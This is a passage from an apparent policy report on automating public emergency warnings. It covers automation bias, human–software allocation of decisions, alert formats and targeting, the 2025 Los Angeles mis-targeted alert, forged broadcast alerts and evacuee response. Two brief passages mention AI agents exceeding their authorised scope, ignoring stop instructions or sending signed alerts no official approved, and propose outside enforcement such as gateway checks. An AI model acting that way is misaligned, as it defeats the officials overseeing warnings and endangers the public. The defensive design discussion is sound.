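Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

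In the model above, a checker who stops only 35 percent of false alerts reduces the expected saving from 6.3 to 2.45. That still exceeds the 0.675 expected loss for the slow hazard, so a mediocre check can be worthwhile when delay does little harm. For the fast hazard, checking was already a poor choice, and a mediocre checker makes it much worse.

Experts are less prone to this bias, but they still show it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

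*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better if the person working alone was more accurate than the AI, and worse if the AI was more accurate. People were apparently not very good at judging when to trust the AI.

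None of these studies concerned public warnings, so applying them here is an inference, but they give an authority reason to doubt that adding a reviewer always makes a system safer. A reviewer is likely to help when they have information the software lacks, such as that the fire brigade is holding an exercise, but may not help when they overrule a good detector on instinct after looking at the same satellite image.

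The design of the review also affects how much officers rely on the software. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's answer, such as having them decide before seeing it. In an experiment with 199 people, these methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although participants liked them less. An alerting authority could do the same by showing the officer the camera image and asking "Is this smoke?" before revealing the software's answer. This adds a few seconds, so it suits flood warnings better than earthquake warnings.

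### Who should decide what

An authority can use different arrangements for different tasks in the same emergency. Software handles some routine tasks well, but an emergency also involves moral choices and trade-offs, and SAPEA concludes that AI is not yet suited to these. The allocation below is a judgement based on the evidence so far, and an authority with unusually good sensors or very few staff might reasonably choose differently.

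| Decision | If people have minutes | If people have hours |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Automatic issue or veto | Approval by one person |
| Area | Zones drawn in advance | Software proposes, a person adjusts |
| Evacuate or shelter | Rule agreed in advance | A person decides |
| People who cannot comply | Prepared lists and local staff | A person sets priorities |
| Change of instruction | Software raises an alarm, a person decides | The same |
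| All-clear | A person decides | A person decides |
| Shutdown of the automation | A person, at once | A person, with a replacement ready |

Activating the system disrupts people's lives, so an official who answers to them should normally take responsibility for it. That official may also know that the alarm comes from a training exercise or a broken gauge. But officials hesitate, and in Valencia in 2024 the phone warning came only after the floods had killed people. For slower hazards, a reasonable compromise is to require approval by a deadline. If the official hasn't answered after ten minutes, the system calls a deputy, and if the deputy doesn't answer, it sends the warning.

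Residents and local officials often know things about an evacuation area that a hazard model leaves out, such as a full campsite or a closed bridge. But software is much faster at comparing a spreading fire with thousands of addresses, and a tired officer drawing a boundary by hand can easily leave out a street. Letting officers add zones freely but requiring them to give a reason for removing one would protect against omissions. However, extra zones put more cars on the road, which slows down the people nearest the fire, so someone should also check route capacity.

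The choice between evacuation and shelter can shift danger from one group to another, for example onto frail patients, and sensor data cannot determine how to weigh those lives. SAPEA finds AI unsuitable for this kind of trade-off. In a chemical leak, however, a frightened official with three minutes to decide may do worse than a simple rule based on wind and distance. Officials can make the moral choice in advance, with expert advice and public debate, and have the software apply it. A person should still be able to override the rule, because it may rely on a road that has since flooded.

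Some people cannot follow the general instruction. Staff who know them are usually better placed to decide what to do, and fire alarm rules already allow for this. Consulting-Specifying Engineer describes parts of hospitals where the alarm may sound only at the nurses' station, and the nurses then carry out the emergency plan. But a city can't rely on individual judgement alone. If 2 percent of 500,000 residents need help to leave, officers working from memory would forget many of those 10,000 people. Software can match a register of these residents to the warning area and request transport, while people decide who goes first if there aren't enough vehicles. Any automatic message should also tell people what to do if they can't follow the main instruction.

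A **change of instruction** reaches people who are already acting on the previous one. In a wildfire evacuation, a person has to consider the families halfway down the mountain before telling everyone to turn back, because the software may not have their locations. Yet people often stick to a plan after the facts have changed, and a program tracking the fire could detect sooner that the evacuation route will be cut off. Software should therefore monitor the assumptions behind the instruction and raise an alarm when one fails. The officer should have to confirm or change the instruction within a set time, and if the officer doesn't respond, the alarm should go to someone else. Reversing the instruction automatically would be risky, since a single bad reading could send traffic in both directions.

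Authorities should be most reluctant to automate the **all-clear**. If it comes too early, people return to the hazard, and a lack of sensor warnings is poor evidence of safety because the fire or flood may have destroyed the sensors. But officials have little to gain from ending an evacuation early and may be blamed if they are wrong, so they may keep people away from their homes and medicines for days longer than necessary. Publishing the conditions for return and a fixed time for the next review would put some pressure on officials to avoid needless delay, without giving the decision to a machine. Cancelling a false earthquake alert is different, because an automatic correction does little harm.

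People must be able to **shut down the automation** if it keeps sending wrong instructions. But operators may also turn it off because it annoys them, or during a real emergency because they don't believe it, and then forget to turn it back on. As precautions, NFPA's fire alarm rules require controls that override an automatic emergency function to show their status visibly, and status indicators to reflect the actual state of the equipment. The valve light at Three Mile Island was misleading because it did not reflect the valve's actual state.

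The owner of a fire alarm system must be told within eight hours if any part of it is impaired, and must keep a record of the impairment for a year after the repair. If the system is out of service for more than eight hours, the service provider reports it to the authorities. Eight hours would be far too long for a flood warning system during a storm, so staff in the control room and its backup should be told of any impairment immediately.

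AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, so designers must enforce limits on automated emergency systems outside the model. For example, the gateway that sends public warnings can block any agent message that names an unapproved zone or lacks an officer's signature. The shutdown control can also withdraw the agent's access to the gateway, which works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop.

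When the software is shut down, staff have to do its work. Kates and Martuscello point out that many of the most capable AI systems depend on a network connection to a remote data centre, so a storm may shut them down without anyone deciding to. Before an authority lets an operator rely on the software, it should check that the operator can find the affected streets on a map, write a message and send it by other means.

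## Writing the instruction and sending it to the right people

After an officer approves a warning, software still has to encode it, pass it through several organisations and deliver it to phones in the right place. Approval doesn't protect the public from mistakes in those later steps. On 9 January 2025, staff in Los Angeles County correctly targeted an evacuation message to a few communities near a wildfire, but nearly 10 million people received it.

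### From the county to the phone

In a letter to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) explained how it handles a fire commander's request to evacuate an area. The commander picks evacuation zones from a map that fire, police and emergency agencies share. A county representative at the command post passes the zones to the alert team in the emergency operations centre. The team writes the message and selects the same zones in software from the company Genasys. Before the county had zone maps, staff drew each area by hand and moved files between systems, which the county describes as time-consuming and prone to errors.

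The software sends the message to a gateway called the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs for more than 2,000 alerting authorities. According to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) order *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), the alerting authority chooses whether the message goes to phones, to radio and television, or to both.

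Mobile companies generally deliver phone warnings by cell broadcast, in which chosen masts transmit one message and every compatible phone in range receives it. This requires no list of numbers, and people don't have to sign up, unlike residents of Paradise, California, who had to sign up for telephone alerts before the 2018 fire. Each phone then checks whether it is inside the target area and normally displays the message only if it is.

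Radio and television stations receive warnings from the gateway over the internet and also from one another. One station's equipment picks up coded tones in another station's broadcast and repeats the warning. The tones carry very little data, but this relay can keep working when the internet fails.

Phone carriers repeat emergency messages at different rates, so some people in the canyon get fewer chances to receive them. In 2021, AT&T repeated each message every 60 seconds, Verizon repeated it once after a minute, and T-Mobile repeated a test message at intervals of four or five minutes. A Verizon customer who drove into the canyon ten minutes after the first transmission would therefore have missed the message.

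### The fields behind the text

Warnings travel between these systems in a standard format, the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP). OASIS, an international standards body, published the current version, *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, in 2010. A CAP message contains text for people to read and coded fields that specify how machines should handle it.

| Field | What it records | What a wrong value can do |
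|---|---|---|
| Status | Whether the message is real, an exercise or a test | Turn a drill into a live warning |
| Message type | Whether it is a new alert, an update or a cancellation | Leave an old instruction active beside the new one |
| Urgency | How soon people should act | Keep an urgent warning off phones |
| Severity | How serious the threat is | The same |
| Certainty | How likely the event is | The same |
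| Response type | The recommended action, such as evacuate or shelter | Contradict the text |
| Area | A polygon, a circle or a code for a county | Send a local order to a whole region |
| Expiry | When the message stops applying | End the warning too early, or keep it active after the danger has passed |

The World Meteorological Organization's *CAP Alert Elements* explains the status values. Everyone a message targets can act on it if it is marked "Actual", only designated participants should act on an "Exercise", and everyone should disregard a "Test". Suppose an officer prepares a drill by copying last year's evacuation message and changing only the status. If someone then sets the status back to "Actual", the drill becomes a real evacuation order, because every other field is already valid. Leaving the status as "Test" when a fire starts is harder to notice, because the log shows that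 the message went out even though receiving systems may discard it.

An authority can protect itself against a single wrong value by making a test harmless in several fields at once. The test could cover an area of open sea, expire after a minute and contain the word "TEST" in its text. The status field doesn't protect against an officer who mistakes a drill for a real emergency, as happened in Hawaii in 2018.

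The fields for urgency, severity and certainty also determine whether the warning reaches phones. Under American rules, a phone warning of an imminent threat must have an urgency of "Immediate" or "Expected", a severity of "Extreme" or "Severe", and a certainty of "Observed" or "Likely". In CAP, "Likely" means a probability above about 50 percent.

That threshold can conflict with the cost-loss rule. In the earlier dam example, a 1 percent chance of failure was enough to justify evacuating the valley, but an officer who entered that probability as it stood could not send the order as an imminent-threat warning. The officer could reasonably base the entry on something that had already happened, such as a leak in the dam, and code it as "Observed". Software that fills in the field from a calculated probability might not do this unless its designers had provided for it.

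### Five things a warning should contain

A usable warning includes its source, the hazard, the place, the time and the action to take. On American phones, this must fit in 360 characters, and mobile companies must also send a version of at most 90 characters for older networks.

Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, give a bad example from a simulated county. A train has derailed and is leaking ammonia. The message places the accident at "MP 28.3 BNSF corridor", announces an "ERZ" for two numbered sectors and tells everyone inside it to "initiate SIP protocols". Here "SIP" stands for "shelter in place", so anyone who doesn't know the abbreviation has to work out the action from the next sentence, which forbids them to evacuate. At about 370 characters, the message is also slightly too long. The following version has 342:

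> Riverside County Emergency Management, 8:15 AM Sept 17: Poison gas (ammonia) is leaking from a derailed train. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of I-49, GO INSIDE NOW. Do not drive away. Close windows and doors. Turn off fans, heating and air conditioning. Stay inside until we message you. If you are elsewhere, stay out of this area.

This version leaves out the milepost, the hazard level and the chemical formula, which residents can't use, and uses the space to explain how to shelter. Some weaknesses remain. A visitor may not know which side of Highway 54 they are on, and promising another message commits the county to sending an all-clear. Good wording can't make up for a wrong decision, so someone who understands the leak still has to confirm that sheltering is safer than leaving.

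The 90-character version might read "Ammonia gas leak north of Hwy 54, west of I-49. Go inside, shut windows. Riverside Co." It has no room for the time or an instruction to turn off the ventilation.

Few officers could write the longer message in two minutes at night, so many authorities prepare templates, which are approved texts with blanks for details such as the place and time. Jeannette Sutton and colleagues developed the Warning Lexicon, which supplies plain statements for these templates about what each of a wide range of hazards can do and how people should respond. An officer chooses the hazard and action, then adds the source, place and time.

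Templates let agencies write most of a message before an emergency, when experts have time to debate the wording. But an officer may choose the wrong template or leave in a road name from the last emergency. Software can easily block a message with an unfilled blank, but an old road name is harder to catch because it looks like a valid entry.

### Drafts and translations by AI

A language model can adapt one message to the length limits of phones, broadcasters and social media much faster than a person can. Snair and colleagues report that emergency managers become more willing to use AI after trying it, although concerns about accuracy, context and cultural sensitivity persist. Their summary includes no accuracy test or error rate, and managers' willingness to use AI is poor evidence that its drafts are right.

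Researchers have measured the accuracy of machine translation for longer, though in medicine rather than public warning. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) ran 100 sets of hospital discharge instructions, 647 sentences in all, through Google Translate. It translated 92 percent of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81 percent into Chinese. About 2 percent of the Spanish sentences and 8 percent of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. Current language models probably do better, and warnings are simpler than discharge instructions, so these figures are not an error rate for translated warnings. But they show that accuracy in one language is little assurance of accuracy in another.

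Nobody can check a translation in a language they can't read, and a dropped "not" in "do not drive away" would reverse the instruction. It is safer to have people translate the templates in advance and let software insert only names and times.

In the few seconds an officer has to review an English draft, they can check the most important details by comparing the place and action with the commander's request and looking at the map. Software is better suited to checking whether every road in the text lies inside the polygon, whether the action matches the response type and whether the length is within the limit. The officer should enter the place and action before the model writes anything, because a fluent draft with the wrong road name is easy to approve.

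An authority can estimate the model's error rate by testing it on past emergencies, but it needs many of them. If reviewers find no serious mistake in 30 drafts, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. They would need about 300 drafts without a serious mistake to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 percent.

### Keeping the message inside the area

The mobile masts that cover a canyon also cover the towns around it. American mobile companies must deliver a phone warning to the whole target area and no more than 0.1 mile (about 160 metres) beyond it. To do this, they rely on phones checking their own location.

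These checks can make a large difference. Suppose the target is a square with two-mile sides, which covers 4 square miles. An overshoot of 0.1 mile on every side increases the alerted area to about 4.8 square miles. If the phones can't check their location and the signal reaches two miles beyond the edge, the alerted area is about 33 square miles, roughly eight times the intended area.

Several exceptions allow that larger overshoot. The 0.1-mile limit doesn't apply to older networks and phones that can't meet it, or to phones with location services turned off. In both cases, mobile companies need only approximate the target area as closely as they can. The limit also doesn't apply to alerts that define their area by a county code instead of a polygon or circle, and the FCC doesn't require precise targeting for the US Geological Survey's earthquake warnings.

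A phone that can't determine its location displays the warning, because the designers preferred false alerts to missed ones. That is sensible for the person holding the phone, but false alerts may lead people to turn warnings off. In 2022, the FCC and 37 emergency agencies ran local tests in which more than two-thirds of the phones capable of checking their location displayed a message they should have hidden. The mobile companies blamed disabled location services. They may be right, but nobody had told the volunteers which setting to use, and the FCC asks whether the phones' method can meet the standard consistently.

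The FCC has proposed ending these exceptions and requiring phones to turn on location services briefly when a warning arrives. Digital rights advocates object that people may have safety reasons for keeping location off, and Apple points out that finding a phone's location drains its battery, which matters in a power cut. King County, Washington, replies that privacy isn't at risk if the location never leaves the phone. This seems right, provided phones delete the location at once and nobody can use it for anything else, as the FCC proposes.

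It may be better for alerts to reach slightly beyond the danger area. Sonoma County, California, told the FCC that it wants precise targeting with a modest overshoot, to warn travellers about to enter the area.

### Los Angeles, 9 January 2025

Los Angeles was already fighting several major wildfires when the Kenneth Fire broke out. At 3:56 p.m., the county's alert team sent a phone warning about it, intended for residents of Calabasas, Agoura Hills and the West Hills community (Los Angeles County, *Emergency Alert Sent in Error*, 2025). The next day, Los Angeles County (2025) said that a correctly targeted alert had left its operations centre.

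The polygon marking the alert's target area never reached FEMA's phone channel, according to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025). Genasys believes a network disruption interrupted the upload. Staff got no warning from its software that the polygon was missing, and the alert went to the whole county and to some people in neighbouring ones.

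Staff cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. The cancellation should have stopped delivery to more phones, but it couldn't correct the warning for people who had already read it. In the meantime, local officials had to inform residents themselves. FOX Weather's *City-wide emergency alert in Los Angeles sent in error to millions* quotes Santa Monica telling its residents that evacuations there were unchanged.

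The wording made the targeting error worse. Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025) reprints the opening of the alert, which named the county fire department but gave the location only as "in your area". The alert didn't name the fire or give a time. Its wording was vague but would have been true in the intended zone. Readers in Long Beach, more than 30 miles from Calabasas, had no way to tell that it was false for them. A place name would have let most of the 10 million recipients recognise the mistake. The county has since added the date and time to its templates.

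Even the correction was unclear about the instruction. The head of the county's emergency office called the message an "evacuation order" in one sentence and a "warning" in the next. In California, an order means leave now and a warning means get ready.

Over the following days, some phones kept displaying old alerts. ABC News obtained a message from that time saying that there were no active alerts and "so far all efforts have been unsuccessful". Early explanations were that mobile masts regaining power had caused the repeats. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia later attributed them to overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of a unique identifier for each message. The FCC found that one mobile company used different identification numbers on each generation of its network, so a phone moving between generations could treat an old alert as new.

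The cause of the original fault is still uncertain. Genasys traced it to one version of its user interface and believes the network disruption caused it, but never managed to reproduce it. A 130-page review that the county commissioned doesn't mention the error. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* reports that, according to one official, the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires. That may be accurate, but it means the county's main study omits the mistake that reached the most people that week.

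After the error, Genasys made its software warn users when an alert is about to go county-wide. The warning is useful even though the cause of the error is unknown, but it works only if the polygon is lost, and the software detects the loss, before the officer confirms the alert.

A check at the gateway would cover both cases. FEMA's system could refuse any message without a polygon, unless the sender had explicitly asked for the whole county, and immediately tell the sender why. It could also show the sender the area it was about to alert and roughly how many people are in it. An officer who expected to reach a few towns would probably not confirm an alert to 10 million people. Refusing a message delays a real warning, so someone would need to be at the desk to correct it. An authority that issues warnings automatically would need a fallback, such as a circle around the hazard.

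### Lane County and the United Arab Emirates

At 1:33 a.m. on 28 August 2026, every phone in Lane County, Oregon, received an alert about a police operation at one house in Eugene. KLCC's *Late night emergency alert sent to all of Lane County* reports that officers thought the suspect had high-powered rifles. The officers asked dispatchers to tell people nearby to evacuate or shelter in place, and to tell everyone else to avoid the area. Police had the man in custody by 1:44.

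KLCC doesn't report whether a dispatcher selected the wrong area or the software lost the right one. A prompt that warns of a county-wide alert would help prevent the first error, but preventing the second also requires a check later in the process. In both Los Angeles and Lane County, the whole county received a warning meant for a small part of it, which suggests software shouldn't treat the county as the default area.

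The public knows even less about the false alerts in the United Arab Emirates in June 2026. Gulf News' *Authorities resolve early warning system glitch* reports that the national emergency authority blamed a "technical fault", apologised and said specialists had fixed it. That phrase could mean a bad sensor, a test with the wrong status, a missing polygon or an intruder, and each would need a different remedy. By contrast, the US Geological Survey explained its false earthquake alert in enough detail for other operators to check their own networks. The Emirati authority also urged people to rely only on official channels, although the false alerts had come through one of them.

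### Forged alerts and the FCC's order

Intruders can also send false alerts. In late 2025, attackers took over equipment at several American radio stations and broadcast emergency tones and an offensive song. Earlier intruders announced a zombie attack and warned cable subscribers of a "radiological hazard". These attacks didn't require much skill. Many stations had never changed the default password on their equipment, and one group found 730 servers whose login page anyone on the internet could reach. In a 2023 national test, about 23 percent of the broadcast alerting units had outdated software or no longer received regular updates.

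The FCC adopted its order on 25 June 2026. The document combines binding rules with proposals on which it invited comments.

| Subject | Adopted | Proposed or open for comment |
|---|---|---|
| Security at broadcasters | Strong passwords, prompt security updates, and firewalls or similar separation | Alerting software instead of dedicated equipment |
| Unsigned alerts | Nothing new | Broadcasters must reject CAP messages without a valid digital signature |
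| Duplicate phone alerts | Nothing new | One identifier for each alert on every network |
| Repeated transmission to phones | Nothing new | At least once a minute while the alert is active |
| Phone geotargeting | Nothing new | An end to the main exceptions |

Broadcasters have 60 days to comply with the security rules once the Federal Register publishes them. Passwords must have at least 15 characters, though a station may use another reliable way of checking who is logging in. The FCC did not extend these rules to phone warnings, because it knew of no successful attack on them. A 2016 study had identified possible attacks, including false alerts from fake mobile masts, so the lack of known cases is only limited reassurance.

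The proposal on signatures would close a gap in the existing rules, which require broadcasters to reject a CAP message with an invalid signature but let them transmit one with no signature at all. A forger can therefore avoid the check by leaving the signature out. To sign a message, the sender's software calculates a short "fingerprint" of the text and fields and encrypts it with a private key. The receiver decrypts it with the matching public key and compares it with a fingerprint of the message that arrived. If anyone has changed a word or moved the polygon, the two won't match.

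Adding signatures to the older chain of coded tones is much harder. An advisory group calculated that a signature would add 8.6 seconds to each message, and the delay would grow with every station that relayed the message. Stations would also need internet access to keep their keys current, but the chain is most valuable when the internet is down.

A valid signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the warning is true or the area is right. The false Hawaii missile alert and the Los Angeles evacuation warning sent to the wrong area both came from the proper authority. An AI agent with access to an authority's signing key could send a properly signed alert that no official had approved, so the gateway would need to check for an officer's own signature.

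## How people respond to automated instructions

People who receive a warning rarely act on it at once. Most first try to find out whether the hazard is real, whether it threatens them and whether the recommended action makes sense. For a flood or a wildfire, this checking often takes far longer than the software takes to detect the hazard and send the message.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

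The Protective Action Decision Model describes the steps between hearing a warning and acting on it. Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry developed it from research on people's behaviour in hurricanes, floods, eruptions and other disasters, and revised it in *The Protective Action Decision Model* (2012). A person has to receive the warning, pay attention to it, understand the words and then answer five questions. The example in the last column of the table is a hypothetical family told to leave a valley below a dam.

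| Stage | Question | What might hold the family up |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Is there a real threat? | The sky is clear and the river looks normal |
| Assess the risk | Do we need to protect ourselves? | They live uphill and don't know if the warning covers their street |
| Look for options | What could we do? | They know of only one road out |
| Compare the options | Which is best? | The road may flood, so they think about going upstairs instead |
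| Act | Do we have to do it now? | One child is still at school |

Few people go through every step in this order. If the source is extremely credible, people may leave immediately without being given a reason. Otherwise, they spend time looking for answers to each question the warning leaves open. Lindell and Perry warn that this search may continue until it is too late to act. They also note that panic is rare, and that bad decisions in disasters come more often from poor information than from poor thinking. Warning designers could therefore prevent some of these decisions by providing better information.

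### Milling

Researchers call the search for confirmation *milling*. People look out of the window, phone relatives, watch their neighbours and check the news. *Developing a Community App for Disaster Actions* (Goodrich, Liu and colleagues, 2023), citing the sociologist Dennis Mileti, puts the resulting delay at minutes to hours.

When a bomb exploded under the World Trade Center in 1993, it disabled the public address system, so the occupants had to decide for themselves what to do. On average, people took about 11 minutes to start leaving one tower and 25 minutes to start leaving the other (Proulx and Fahy, 1997, *The Time Delay to Start Evacuation*). A few were still at their desks six hours later (Wagner, 2021, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*). In drills that Proulx ran in apartment buildings, residents typically started leaving within about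 three minutes if the alarm was easy to hear, but took eight to ten minutes if it wasn't.

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) reports a simulation in which only 42 percent of participants took the right action within 20 minutes of receiving the text message "Flood risk in your area". Most of the others ignored it, weren't sure it concerned them or waited for confirmation. The message contained no instruction or place name, so the result is probably due more to the poor message than to slow recipients.

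These delays affect what is worth automating. Suppose a flood will arrive in an hour, an officer takes five minutes to check the warning, and residents then mill for 25 minutes. Removing the officer's check saves five minutes at most. A message that answers the residents' questions could save more, and the officer's check may catch a message that leaves them unanswered.

Milling also protects people from false alerts. During the Los Angeles fires, a resident of Long Beach who checked with the city before packing the car could have learned that the evacuation message was not meant for them. This works only if the second source is independent, because a county's text message, app and website may all repeat the same mistake.

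The sources people turn to can be unreliable too. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes how AI-generated videos of enormous waves spread within minutes when phones around the Pacific received tsunami alerts in July 2025. Many got millions of views before fact-checkers could respond. Genuine posts can also mislead. During a wildfire near San Jose, California, in 2020, people in the city read posts from residents on the far side of the mountains, where the fire was burning, and concluded that they had to leave too. Goodrich and colleagues propose an app that displays official messages beside recent posts from the user's own area. This might shorten milling, but their paper proposes the design without testing it.

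### False alerts and the next warning

Officials often fear that people who have received a false alert will ignore the next warning. Roulston and Smith included this effect in their calculation of when to warn, but admitted that nobody knew how false alarms actually affect people's response. Tornado warnings in the United States are a useful test because forecasters issue many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms.

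The strongest evidence that false alerts do harm comes from casualties. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes over almost two decades and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that residents of counties with more false warnings were less likely to report taking protective action.

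Other studies found that false alarms had little or no effect on how people responded to later warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false warnings in a county didn't predict whether people said they took shelter. Dow and Cutter (1998) questioned coastal residents in the Carolinas after two hurricanes threatened them in one summer, and found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little influence on whether people left for the second.

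Trainor's and Lim's groups also found that people's estimates of how many warnings were false didn't match the real figures. This makes the casualty result harder to explain, because residents are unlikely to lose patience over an error rate they haven't noticed. They may be reacting to a few memorable mistakes, or areas with many false warnings may differ in some other way that Simmons and Sutter couldn't measure.

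LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested how false warnings affect decisions in a laboratory game about when to salt icy roads. Players made worse decisions when the share of false warnings was very high or very low, but reducing that share slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the advice improved decisions more.

An alerting authority should therefore expect frequent false alerts to reduce compliance somewhat, but the evidence is too mixed to justify withholding a warning that the cost-loss rule supports. None of these warnings came from an AI system, and people may be more or less forgiving of a machine than of a human forecaster. Surveys of compliance can also miss people who have switched off warnings on their phones, because they never receive the next warning and so don't disobey it.

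### The robot experiment

People can also be too willing to follow an instruction. The best-known example is an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology by Robinette, Li and colleagues (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). Twenty-six participants, who didn't know the purpose of the study, each followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. For half of them, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before it found the right one (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016).

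In the conference room, participants shut the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of going back to the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

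Further trials with other participants brought the total to 42. In some, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others, it pointed towards a dark room with furniture in the way, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it and three took the marked exit. A later paper from the same group gives the figures as 40 who followed or waited and two who left on their own.

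The result is less alarming than it first appears because the exit at the back was real, so following the robot would not have harmed anyone in the main experiment. The evidence that people will follow a robot into danger comes from the few participants who faced the dark room. The participants were mostly college students. All of them met a robot, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have used the marked doorway without one. A hidden researcher steered the robot throughout, so the experiment measured how people respond to something that looks automatic, not how well an AI system guides them.

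It is unclear whether the participants trusted the robot. According to *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018), many never noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. Others smelled the smoke but didn't feel in danger, or assumed it was part of the experiment. When asked, 81 percent said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but they may have inferred this from what they had just done. Their situation differs from that of operators with automation bias, who usually have other instruments to check.

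The group's earlier simulations had produced the opposite result. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments in which people had to escape a virtual maze and could choose a robot guide. When the researchers presented the maze as an emergency, a single failure halved people's willingness to use the robot again, according to Wagner et al. When only a cash bonus was at stake, people said they had lost trust in the robot but often followed it anyway. Results for the same kind of robot thus differed between the questionnaire, the simulation and the smoky hallway, and only the hallway experiment tested how people behave when they smell smoke.

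A larger follow-up by a team that included Wagner supports the original result. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, some alone and some in groups. A robot offered to lead them to a farther, less familiar exit, and about 95 percent followed it.

Robots don't always have this much influence. Wagner cites another team's trial in which a physical robot influenced only about 12 percent of evacuees. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) ran a simulation in which a robot's directions differed from the crowd's movement. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions, so a robot that points away from the crowd should probably give a reason.

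*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust as one reason evacuation robots should keep out of people's way rather than guide them. That would prevent a faulty robot from leading people into a fire, but it would leave visitors in a smoky corridor to find the exit themselves. A compromise might be to let robots point only to exits that an independent sensor or a person has confirmed are open.

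### Trust in warnings from AI

Recent research on AI-issued warnings mostly records what people say they would do. In two online experiments with 599 residents of China, *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* found that people trusted government warnings more than AI ones. Trust and the intention to act were higher still when both sources agreed. When the sources disagreed, participants tended to follow the more serious warning because they expected to regret ignoring it. If people behave this way in a real emergency, an AI app that exaggerates a flood could lead them to ignore a correct official instruction to stay where they are.

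*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) reports how much 55 Colombian students would trust different guides in unpredictable situations. AI scored 3.2 on average, below adults at 3.7 and peers at 3.6 but above voice assistants at 2.8. Trust in AI also seems to vary with age. In a 2021 Melbourne survey cited in the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people aged 18 to 44 trusted AI in disaster management more than those over 55 did.

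These opinions don't necessarily conflict with the robot experiment. A robot labelled as an emergency guide appears to have the backing of whoever runs the building. Likewise, a county that uses AI to draft an evacuation message sends it under its own name, so recipients will probably judge it as a message from the county. If the message is wrong, the county's reputation is likely to suffer, whichever program wrote it.

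### How instructions cause congestion

An instruction can make itself wrong. If software sends everyone along the fastest route, that route may no longer be the fastest.

Suppose 600 people have to leave a building with two exits, and each exit lets 60 people through per minute. The near exit is a one-minute walk away and the far exit is three minutes away. The system sends everyone to the near exit because it is closest. The queue takes ten minutes to clear, so the last person gets out after 11 minutes. Anyone behind the first 120 people would have got out sooner through the empty far exit.

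| Instruction | Last person out |
|---|---|
| Everyone to the near exit | 11 minutes |
| 360 to the near exit, 240 to the far exit | 7 minutes |
| Everyone to the near exit, then everyone still inside to the far exit after 2 minutes | 14 minutes |

Splitting the crowd works best when both queues end at the same time, which happens here when 360 people go to the near exit. The last row shows what can happen when software reacts to congestion it caused. After two minutes, it detects a long queue at the near exit and none at the far one, so it redirects the remaining 540 people to the far exit. They spend three minutes walking and nine minutes in a new queue, while the near exit is empty. Software that updates its directions should therefore redirect only part of the crowd and predict where people already on their way will be when the redirected group arrives. Wagner adds that people may become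 confused if one robot sends them back towards another.

A staged evacuation instead helps by letting the people in most danger leave first. Suppose 100 of the 600 people are in the room where the fire started, smoke will make that room deadly after four minutes, and the queue for the near exit reaches back into it. If everyone heads for that exit together, only 180 people get out in the first four minutes, including about 30 of the 100 in danger. If those 100 go first, they are all out after two minutes and 40 seconds. The last of the 600 still leaves after 11 minutes, provided the others start early enough to keep the exit in constant use. Combining both methods gets the 100 out just as fast and everyone else out within seven minutes.

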